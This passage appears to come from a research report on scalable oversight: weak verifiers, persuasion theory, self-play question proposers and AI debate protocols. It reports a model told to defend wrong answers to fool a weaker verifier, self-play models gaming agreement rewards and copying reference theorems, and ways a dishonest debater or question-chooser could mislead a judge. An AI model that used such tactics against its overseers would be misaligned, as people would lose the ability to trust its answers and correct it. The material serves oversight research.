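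More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, a true claim is guaranteed only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of surviving 20 checks. A longer review therefore protects better against false claims but puts true ones at greater risk of rejection, and for some tasks no length satisfies both requirements.

The guarantee covers one review of one fixed claim. If a model can revise a rejected claim and try again, each attempt has up to a 5% chance of getting a false claim accepted. Over twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one false claim is accepted could reach 64%. The organiser's reliability is another weak point, because c must hold even when the model gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check.

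### Simulations without people

Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out these checks. Zhang and colleagues instead report simulated deliberations, most of them from Sedoc and colleagues, in which language models played both prover and verifier. The verifier asked about whatever it found suspicious and used neither random checks nor the evidence threshold, so the results don't test the guarantee. They do show how well a model's own choice of questions separates right answers from wrong ones.

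In the table, an answer counts as accepted only if the stronger model never changed it. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The other runs used 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

| Questioned model and verifier | Questions | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
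| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA Diamond, the Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini verifiers were useful filters, although they rejected many right answers. On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. The difference could be chance, but Sedoc and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that Haiku challenged claims it half understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. A weak verifier that asks about the claims it doubts may therefore focus on the parts of a subject where it needs the least help.

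A verifier's strictness depends on more than which models are paired. In the GPQA Diamond run in the table, which paired Sonnet and Haiku, Haiku accepted 54.5% of the answers, and 93.5% of those were right. In another run with the same pair, it accepted 77%, and 84.2% of those were right. When Sonnet played both roles within a single response, it accepted every answer unless the instructions required at least one challenge.

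Questioning and repetition can each catch errors that the other misses. Sedoc and colleagues also asked Sonnet each GPQA Diamond question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 142 questions, and 12 of these unanimous answers were wrong. After questioning, Haiku did not accept 8 of those 12. Conversely, the eight answers disagreed on 9 of the 13 questions where Haiku accepted a wrong answer. A verifier could reasonably use both methods.

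Sedoc and colleagues assume that the questioned model defends the answer it considers best. Zhang and colleagues dropped this assumption in two further tests. They gave Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA Diamond question and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

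Those rates are lower than the 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes that Haiku accepted on the same benchmark. With only 47 honest mistakes, this difference could also be chance, but another possible explanation is the choice of questions. The researchers made Sonnet lie on every question, including many where Haiku could probably spot a wrong answer easily, whereas honest mistakes happen mostly on hard questions. A model that could choose when to lie would presumably do so on hard questions, so an average over the whole benchmark may understate how often it would succeed.

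## What happens when the stronger model proposes the questions?

The stronger model may be better than anyone else at finding where the verifier is mistaken. A random sample of questions tests a misconception only as often as it comes up in use, and a verifier seldom tests a belief it has no reason to doubt. The stronger model can propose questions that target the misconception directly, as a teacher picks an example to correct a pupil. But the same ability lets it pick questions that make it look good or on which the verifier is easy to sway.

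### How much a chosen example can teach

Suppose a program works on files up to 412 megabytes and fails on anything larger. The verifier is told only that the limit is a whole number of megabytes, at most 1,000, and can find it only by running the program. If it tries sizes at random, it needs 1,500 tests on average to try both 412 and 413. If it picks the sizes itself and halves the remaining range each time, it needs at most ten. A stronger model that already has the correct limit can propose just two tests: 412, which works, and 413, which fails.

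The verifier runs both tests itself, so it doesn't have to trust the model, but it does have to be right that there is only one limit. If the program also fails on files of exactly 256 megabytes, both test results are still accurate, but the verifier will be wrong about which files make the program fail. Halving the range would also miss that fault, while random testing would find it after 1,000 tests on average. A helpful model would propose a third test at 256 megabytes, but the verifier can't tell from the first two whether the model has left out a test.

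### When the prosecutor designs the investigation

A party that chooses the evidence can gain a lot even if it reports every result honestly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both initially think a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides whom to summon, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

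His best design always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and points to guilt with probability 3/7 if the defendant is innocent. Then

$$\Pr(\text{incriminating}) = 0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6, \qquad \Pr(\text{guilty} \mid \text{incriminating}) = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5,$$

which is just enough for a conviction. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| Investigation | Convicted | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Judge's mistakes |
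|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Fully informative | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prosecutor's design | 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The judge convicts 60 people although she knows only 30 are guilty. She makes as many mistakes as she would have by acquitting everyone without an investigation.

This is a problem for agreement protocols. Once the result is in, the judge and the prosecutor agree exactly on the probability of guilt, which is either 0.5 or 0 and perfectly calibrated in both cases. Nobody has lied, but the judge's verdicts are no better than before.

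A stronger model could do the same with questions, and it would need no information about its own reliability, just as the prosecutor needs none about who is guilty. Suppose the verifier gives the model a 30% chance of being reliable and will accept it at 50% or higher. The model proposes twenty questions that a reliable model always gets right and an unreliable one gets right 95.8% of the time. An unreliable model then has a 42% chance of a perfect score (0.958²⁰), so a perfect score raises the probability of reliability to just above 50%. The verifier therefore accepts the model about 60% of the time.

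The prosecutor gains only because the verdict depends on a cutoff. After his investigation, the judge's average probability of guilt is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before, and no investigation he designs can change that average. If a verifier adopts the probability that the test produces, and the model's gain is proportional to that probability, the model gains nothing on average by designing the test. In Lovén and Tarkoma's analysis of approval rules, cutoffs also gave the model a reason to misreport.

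A stricter cutoff forces the prosecutor to choose a more informative test. If the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least t, the prosecutor can convict at most 0.3/t of defendants. With t = 0.9, that is 33 defendants in 100, of whom about three are innocent. A judge who could commit to this cutoff in advance would make about three mistakes instead of 30.

The prosecutor also has to know the judge's threshold, which is how probable guilt must be before the judge convicts. Robertson extends the example to a judge who particularly dislikes convicting innocent people. The prosecutor gains even if this dislike is extreme, but only if he doesn't underestimate it. If he designs the investigation for a threshold of 0.5 and the judge's threshold is 0.6, the judge never convicts. A verifier that keeps its exact threshold secret therefore gives the model a reason to propose a more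 demanding test.

A weak verifier could easily do worse than the judge, who knows how often innocent people fail the investigation. Suppose the verifier believes that an unreliable model would pass the proposed questions only 10% of the time, when it would always pass. A pass then raises the verifier's probability that the model is reliable from 30% to 81%, although it provides no evidence of reliability. The judge can also rely on the prosecutor's report. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* drops this assumption and lets the interested party sometimes replace the official report with a message of its choice. A stronger model might have the same opportunity if it can influence how its answers are scored.

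### Who picks the one fact to check

A verifier that can check part of a claim has more power than the judge, but the rule for choosing that part matters. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a speaker who always wants the listener to accept and a listener who can check only one of two facts. In one example, a worker describes his performance in two previous jobs to an employer who has time to interview only one of the earlier employers.

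Suppose each performance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the employer wants to hire the worker only if the two add up to at least 1. The table shows how often different rules lead to the wrong decision.

| Rule | Wrong hires | Wrong rejections | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer always checks the first job and requires 1/2 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Worker picks the job, and the employer requires 1/2 | 25% | 0% | 25% |
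| Worker picks the job, and the employer requires 2/3 | 11.1% | 5.6% | 16.7% |
| Worker describes both jobs, and the employer checks one at random | 25% | 0% | 25% |

The worker points to his better job. If the employer keeps the old bar of 1/2, every qualified worker passes, but so do many unqualified ones. Raising the bar to 2/3 corrects for the worker's choice, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule makes fewer errors. This is an argument for letting the better-informed party choose. *Information transmission in persuasion models* (2024) has a related result, in which a firm can sometimes gain by letting a job candidate pick one of several evaluation tracks.

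The answer changes when the claim is about how two facts relate. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a lawyer argues for a suspect's release because two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to question only one of them. Suppose each witness could have given any of ten accounts, and all 100 combinations are equally likely. The lawyer's claim is false in the ten combinations where the accounts match, so a judge who always accepted it would be wrong in ten cases. If the lawyer picks the witness, or the judge uses any other rule without randomness, the judge is wrong in at least nine. But if the lawyer has to state both accounts and the judge checks one at random, a lawyer whose witnesses agree must misstate one account, and the judge catches this half the time, which reduces the errors to five on average.

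Letting the speaker choose is best when higher values always favour acceptance and some further conditions hold. Many claims that a stronger model might defend are more like the lawyer's. For example, two sessions in the conference schedule from the first section can each look fine but need the same room at the same time. Debaters who propose subclaims can similarly point to parts that look sound on their own.

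A single check cannot prevent every wrong decision. Suppose an employer wants workers who did well in both jobs. Two workers who each did well in only one job can make the same claims as a worker who did well in both, and a single check can expose at most one of the two. Under any rule, the probabilities of a wrong decision for these three workers therefore add up to at least 1. With two facts, the best rule never errs more than a third of the time.

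These results assume that the listener sets a rule in advance, although Glazer and Rubinstein also show that the listener always has a best rule that they would have no reason to abandon after hearing the speaker. In *Selected Facts*, the speaker instead picks which fact to reveal. In the equilibrium that is best for her, she doesn't always reveal her strongest fact, so the listener has to allow that she may be understating her case.

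### When silence is bad news

A verifier can sometimes learn from what the model leaves out. Frechette (2017) compares how much a receiver learns under different rules. In theory, the receiver learns nothing from claims that nobody can verify, everything when the sender can either prove or withhold facts, and some information from a design like the prosecutor's.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the argument about provable facts in 1981. Suppose a model has measured its reliability on tax questions on a scale from 1 to 10, with every grade equally likely, and can either prove its grade or say nothing. If every model stayed silent, the verifier would assume the average, 5.5, so models with a 6 or more would do better to show their grades. The silent models would then average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 would show theirs, followed by those with a 3 and then those with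 a 2. Only models with a 1 would gain nothing by proving their grade, so the verifier could treat silence as a 1.

The argument fails if a silent model might have nothing to show. Suppose half of all models never measured their reliability on tax questions. Models that know their grade is 4 or lower then stay silent, and the average grade behind a silence is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 5.5 + 0.2 \times 2.5}{0.5 + 0.2} \approx 4.6.$$

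A model that knows it deserves a 1 can therefore pass for a 4.6.

It also fails if the protocol allows too few questions. If the model can propose only twenty, it has to leave out nearly every topic, so the absence of tax questions means little. The verifier can fix this by listing topics and requiring a result on each, but only for topics it has thought of.

People don't always draw the right conclusion even when the argument holds. In laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one participant decided whether to disclose private information to another. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders were right on average about how receivers would act. A VoxEU column concludes that policymakers should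 help customers understand what silence implies. A human verifier would probably need similar help, but feedback can't provide it on questions whose answers nobody learns.

### Models that write their own problems

Self-play training provides some experimental evidence about models that choose questions. A proposer writes problems and a solver tries to answer them. Often a single model does both, and developers train it on the results. In the system that Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built, the problems are about short Python programs, so a computer can run each program to check the answer. If the solver succeeds on a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

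$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1, \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A problem earns no reward if the solver always or never gets it right. Among the rest, harder problems earn more. Malformed or invalid proposals receive a penalty of up to 1. The trained models scored 1.8 points higher on average than earlier models trained on problems that people selected.

Other systems measure difficulty and check tasks differently. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest difficulty reward to a task the solver completes half the time. A task the solver completes once in eight attempts earns 0.25 for difficulty, compared with 0.875 under the formula above. The proposer also has to complete each task itself, which shows that the task is possible. For optimisation problems, *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and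 colleagues, 2026) gives no reward if an outside program can't solve the proposed problem.

These checks matter because a low success rate, like a disagreement with the verifier, can mean that a question has no definite answer.

### What happens without a filter

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much depends on a filter that decides which proposed problems the solver trains on. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to predict what a Python program would print for a given input. The filter ran each proposed program twice and admitted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times. With the filter off, any proposal that the software could parse entered the training data.

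They also varied the rewards. The solver gave 16 answers to each problem. In some runs, each answer earned a reward if it matched the program's real output. In others, its reward was the share of the 16 answers that agreed with it, whether or not they were right. The proposer earned more when the solver failed more often, with failure judged against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed.

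Pu and colleagues repeated all seven combinations on a synthetic task with 15 simple operators, in which every valid expression produces exactly one whole number.

| Filter | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Coding accuracy | Synthetic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
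| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 on coding and 0.53 on the synthetic task. On coding, every run with the filter improved and every run without it collapsed, whichever rewards Pu and colleagues used. With the filter on, a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself did nearly as well as one rewarded for being right.

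Without the filter, the solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time. Within about 200 training steps, their reward was close to its maximum of 1, while their accuracy was close to zero. The solvers rewarded for real outputs also failed, but because the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or the display of decimals, so there was no stable right answer to learn.

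The synthetic task can't produce ambiguous programs like these, and solvers rewarded for real outputs stayed near their starting accuracy even without the filter. Those rewarded for agreement still got worse. Each run used 150 test problems, which gives each accuracy on this task a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points. The filter's benefit for solvers rewarded for real outputs is uncertain here, but the falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large to dismiss as chance.

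Pu and colleagues found that on coding without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used real outputs, which they call a paradox. They suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner problems, which made it easier for the solver to settle on a single answer. That explanation fits poorly with the rest of the data. The filter also selects clean problems, yet with it on, the same pair of rewards reached 0.67. On the synthetic task, the fall was smaller when the proposer's reward used real outputs.

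### A filter that leaks

Pu and colleagues then varied the chance that the filter would admit a problem it should have rejected, using the rewards based on claimed outputs and agreement. At 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its accuracy on separate coding tests fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20%, but was 0.004 at 40%.

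This collapse did not show up in the average score on a broader set of tests covering several kinds of problem. At 40%, that average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, because it included easier and less closely related problems. The gap on the training problems was the earliest sign, but measuring it required the real outputs, which the solver's reward didn't use.

Adding the leak later didn't help. In one run, Pu and colleagues used a strict filter for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 under a strict filter throughout. Yet a 5% leak from the start did almost no harm, so individual runs may vary considerably.

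Even with a strict filter, the proposer ran out of useful problems late in training, when fewer than 1% of its proposals entered the training data. The solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the older problems. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside. A verifier that relied entirely on a model's proposals might face the same shortage.

### Rewards for teaching, and how proposers exploit them

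Difficulty is a crude measure of what a problem can teach, since two equally hard problems may exercise different skills. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead rewards a proposer by comparing how training on a correct solution to its problem would change the solver's parameters with the change that would improve the solver's performance on a set of reference problems. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the directions of the two changes, which is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they are perpendicular.

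In the coding experiments, the references were 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. The table shows average accuracy late in training on three coding and five mathematics benchmarks.

| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Match with reference problems | 58.4% | 50.4% |

This somewhat supports the comparison with a teacher, because a proposer guided by what the solver needed to learn did better than one guided by difficulty alone. The mathematics gain is tentative, though, because the method's three runs varied by almost three points and the proposer without a reward had only one run.

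The method went wrong when the proposer could see its target. In experiments with mathematical proofs, each proposal started from a theorem the solver had already proved, and that theorem's proof was the reference. The easiest way to match it was to propose the same theorem again. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed. With the difficulty reward, the share of near-copies had fallen below 1% by iteration 40. The developers then multiplied the method's reward by one minus the overlap in wording, so a proposal that shared 90% of its wording with the original kept a tenth of its reward. This suppressed the copying, and the solver proved as many theorems as it did with the difficulty reward, in 40% less computing time.

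Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, reward a proposer on open-ended questions that no program can check. It writes a question and a hint, and another model, the generator, answers without the hint. The reward measures how much less likely the hint makes that first answer:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\Big].$$

Here q is the question, h the hint, and π the probability the generator gives to each of the T tokens (words or parts of words) in its first answer. If the hint halves the probability of every token, δ is about 0.69. A large δ is supposed to mean that the question was hard and the hint supplied something the generator lacked.

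Huang and colleagues added penalties because a proposer could raise δ in unhelpful ways. Hints lose 0.03 for every 100 characters beyond the first 200, which discourages padding. Questions also lose an amount equal to the share of the batch that closely resembles them, such as 0.25 for a question in a group that makes up a quarter of the batch. Malformed proposals receive −1. The generator then trains to prefer the answers it gives with hints, but only on the half of the examples with the smallest δ, because very large shifts can destabilise training.

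This reward does not check whether the hint is true. A false but convincing hint could shift the generator's answers as much as a correct one, and Huang and colleagues' theoretical guarantee is useful only if hints usually improve the answers. Their trained models improved by up to 5.21 points on a mathematics competition, so many of the hints were probably helpful, but their proposer had no incentive to mislead.

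### What carries over to a verifier's trust

These self-play proposers earn rewards for difficulty or for related measures of what a problem can teach, not for winning a verifier's trust. Easy questions reduce a reward based on difficulty, but they can help a model gain a verifier's acceptance. The experiments therefore don't show how often a stronger model would choose questions that make it look good, or how well such questions would win a person's trust.

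The experiments show that training can lead a model to exploit weaknesses in a scoring rule without any intention to deceive. The proposers produced copies and ambiguous programs because their rewards allowed it. A model trained to reach agreement could similarly drift towards questions on which the verifier agrees easily. The proof experiments also suggest that any reference questions the verifier uses to judge the model's proposals should be hidden from the model.

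A filter on proposed questions seems worth having too, but it would not stop a model from proposing questions that make it look better than it is. The routine questions in the first section's example could all be clear, answerable and distinct, so they would pass a filter for validity. Letting the verifier sample from the model's proposals wouldn't help either if all of them were routine. The filter in Pu and colleagues' experiments also depended on running each program, and most questions that people can't check have no equivalent test.

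A developer could make the incentive more like the one in self-play by rewarding the model for questions that the verifier initially gets wrong, provided that an independent check confirms the right answer. This would encourage the model to propose questions that the verifier can learn from, at least where such a check exists. It wouldn't encourage the model to reveal its own mistakes, because the model would get no reward for a question that it gets wrong and the verifier gets right.

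## Who chooses the subclaim in a debate?

A model has little reason to point out its own mistakes, but a second model can earn a reward for pointing them out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two models see the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the model that gave the most true, useful information. The debate is a zero-sum game, and the proposal's central claim is that lying in it is harder than refuting a lie. If so, both debaters do best by telling the truth.

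Neither debater picks the top-level question. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), training draws each question at random from a distribution μ, and a protocol succeeds if the trained model answers almost all questions from μ correctly. Whoever sets μ therefore decides which questions the success condition covers. In the debate-based safety case described earlier, the questions from μ are those the model meets in use. The debaters can influence which subclaim the debate examines next, to a degree that depends on the protocol.

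### One path through a large argument

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The debate follows only one line of argument, so the judge never hears about beaches or the weather. But if both debaters always choose their strongest reply, that line should be the one that decides the question.

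Counting prime numbers shows how much work this can save the judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and claims 41,538 for the lower half and 36,962 for the upper. The lower count is right, so Bob chooses the upper half. Alice splits that half in two, Bob again chooses the half with the false count, and after at most twenty rounds they reach a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up at each step and test whether that last number is prime. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no false count to choose.

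With perfect debaters, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however many steps that takes. But Bob has to know which half contains the lie, so in the prime example he has to have counted the primes himself.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob's task was harder when people played the debaters and the judge. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe such experiments from around 2020, in which they repeatedly changed the rules for choosing a subclaim. At first, dishonest debaters steered the conversation away from the weak parts of their arguments. The researchers then had both debaters state explicit claims and objections, one of which was selected to pursue. If the debater who selected was picked at random, a dishonest debater could keep the debate from ending by raising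 the same question every time they were picked. The researchers then deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing. If only one debater accepted the deduction, that debater chose, and if both did, one of them was picked at random to choose.

These rules divide up the choice, but they don't help an honest debater who can't tell which subclaim to choose. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two different large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number has factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice splits the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false. If Bob picks a range at random, he has a one-in-ten chance of picking the one with the factor, and Alice then splits his range into ten more. After six rounds, the chance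 that his range contains the factor is one in a million, and almost 300 rounds remain.

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know it contains a flaw, but neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because an honest debater could probably convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof that the fast test works. They were more worried by the physics questions in their experiments, which were about topics like icebergs and trains on a circular track. For all of these questions, they could construct false arguments that looked much like honest ones.

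In their recipe, a dishonest debater defending a wrong answer looks for a related subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true even though the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that this subclaim supports the answer. If the debate moves on to the subclaim, there is a 50% chance that the debater is now defending something true. If the subclaim is false, the debater repeats the trick. After ten such moves, the chance of defending something true is 99.9%.

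A judge who checks individual steps has trouble telling a long honest argument from an obfuscated one, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is also right. If an argument has one flaw in 10,000 steps, a hundred random checks will miss it 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that an argument deserves trust only if a random search would find a flaw when the conclusion is wrong, either because the argument is short enough to search or because its conclusion can't be wrong unless many steps are. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that meet this condition.

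### Writing out every step

One remedy, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is for Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob looks for a bad step, and the human judges only the step in dispute. If the argument has a million steps, Alice writes and Bob reads all of them, but the human may need to check just one. Bob no longer has to guess where the flaw is, because he can examine every step with about as much effort as Alice spent writing it.

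The honest debater can win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. For a legal contract written by an AI, a person would read a small, fixed number of sentences. People supply these judgements only during training. The debate still takes place once the model is in use, and users rely on Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

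The drawback is the length of the argument. For a piece of software, Alice would have to supply documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an argument people can check may be far too long to produce even when the model's own reasoning is short. A model may have learned concepts that let it see an answer quickly, as an experienced doctor does, without being able to justify each concept to a layperson.

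### Letting the prover pick where the estimator is wrong

Prover–estimator debate, from the 2025 paper by the same researchers, goes back to examining a single path but changes who picks it. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how probable he thinks a "yes" is.
2. Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability, which can depend on the answers to earlier subclaims.
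4. Alice picks a subclaim on which to continue and, if she thinks Bob's probability for it is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process with that subclaim. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly.

In every round, the rules also check whether Bob's probability for the current claim fits the probabilities he gives its subclaims. Alice's reward is

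$$w_k \, a \,(m - p).$$

Here p is Bob's probability for the current claim, and a is −1 if Alice called it too high, +1 if she called it too low and 0 if she accepted it. To find m, the protocol draws an answer for every subclaim using Bob's probabilities. If those answers support the claim, m is 1; otherwise it is 0. In the last round, m is the human's verdict. Suppose Bob gave a claim 0.9, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply only 0.6. On average, Alice gains 0.3 times the weight w_k if she called 0.9 too high, and loses the same amount if she called it too low. The weights grow quickly from round to round. With weights of 1, 4, 16 and 64, for example, an honest Alice who shows that Bob is completely wrong in the fourth round gains more than she could have lost in the first three.

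The reversal helps because Bob no longer has to find the flaw. When he had to choose among ten subclaims and nobody could tell which one was false, he would pick a true one and lose nine times out of ten in the first round alone. Now he can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, and Alice has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. She can't find the flaw either, so she will most likely pick a true subclaim, for which Bob's probability is off by only 0.1. If she splits that subclaim into ten more, he can give each a 99% chance and be off by only 0.01, so the obfuscated argument gains her almost nothing.

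### What the proof gives, and on which questions

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob can assign probabilities that she can't tell from the truth on average, using not much more computation than she does. The proof builds this Bob step by step, correcting his probabilities wherever Alice would have spotted an error. Nobody could carry out this construction, because every correction uses the true answers. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists, and training would have to find him by other means. The bound on his size also quadruples with every extra subclaim Alice may present at once, which is a factor of about a million for ten subclaims, so she has to keep her lists short.

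The guarantee holds only on average over the questions from μ. It allows Bob's probabilities to be badly wrong on a particular question, and Alice may notice and benefit, as long as this happens rarely enough. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence of whether she was right. The theorem limits how much she can expect to gain by lying over many questions. If training reaches the equilibrium the theorem describes, and nearly all questions have arguments of the right kind, Alice answers more than 1−4ε of the questions correctly. With ε = 0.01, that is more than 96%.

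The remaining 4% can be any questions. If μ is the earlier mix of 95% routine and 5% hard questions, Alice could be wrong on 80% of the hard ones and still meet the standard. If the developers train only on routine questions, the theorem guarantees nothing about hard ones.

### Arguments that survive small errors

An honest Alice has a problem of her own. If her conclusion needs every subclaim to be true, Bob can defeat it by expressing a little doubt about each one. Prover–estimator debate therefore needs stable arguments, in which small errors about the subclaims shrink on the way to the conclusion. In the form that the main theorem uses, if p and q are two ways of assigning probabilities to the subclaims, then

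$$|p_i - q_i| < \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \big|\Pr\nolimits_p(\text{conclusion}) - \Pr\nolimits_q(\text{conclusion})\big| < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose Bob lowers the probability of each of three true subclaims from 1 to 0.9. If the conclusion needs only two of the three, its probability falls to 0.972, a change of less than 0.05. If it needs all three, its probability falls to 0.729, so the argument isn't stable.

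When no stable argument exists, Alice may lose while telling the truth, but she still can't expect to gain by lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety. The exception is their suggested method for making an argument stable, which replaces each piece of evidence with a vote among several independent pieces. The result is safe only if the pieces really are independent, which the protocol doesn't check. For example, three studies that rely on the same faulty data would count as three independent votes.

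When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but argued that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of the original problem. She had wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A protocol that rejects anything resembling an obfuscated argument also rejects honest proofs in which every step has to be right. Irving agreed that the result wasn't a substantial update on that question.

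Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes the two models are similar and that Bob can see Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice is much stronger, she can presumably steer the debate to points Bob can't defend. The estimator therefore has to be another strong model, and a weak verifier can only be the judge. A third objection was that Alice both writes the subclaims and picks among them, so she could exploit any systematic bias in the judge. For example, if people always find cheerful claims more probable, she can word her subclaims cheerfully. Irving called this a big issue that needs more work.

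### Letting the opponent draw at random

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) return the choice of subclaim to Bob but take away most of his discretion. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob first checks how easily errors in the subclaims could change the conclusion. If the argument is too sensitive to such errors, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob draws a subclaim at random, with probabilities set by the rules. Alice and Bob repeat this to a fixed depth, and a human judges the last subclaim.

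Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of 90 papers support it, and Alice says that 60 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 45 papers support it, so she must have misreported at least 15 of her 60. Checking one of those 60 at random therefore has at least a 15/60 = 1/4 chance of exposing her. Alice could instead claim the narrowest possible majority, such as 50 papers out of 99. A single misreported paper is enough to make that claim wrong, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

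The table shows how this changes with the size of the majority she claims among 99 papers. The sensitivity, ρ, is one divided by the smallest chance of catching her.

| Papers Alice says support the claim | Fewest misreports if there is no majority | Chance that one draw finds a misreport, at least | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
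| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

If the rules allow a sensitivity of at most 4, Alice can defend a majority of 66 but not a majority of 60. She loses the debate about 50 papers even if exactly 50 do support the claim. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural, since an argument that depends on every one of many fuzzy human judgements deserves suspicion. But the restriction prevents the protocol from confirming some true claims.

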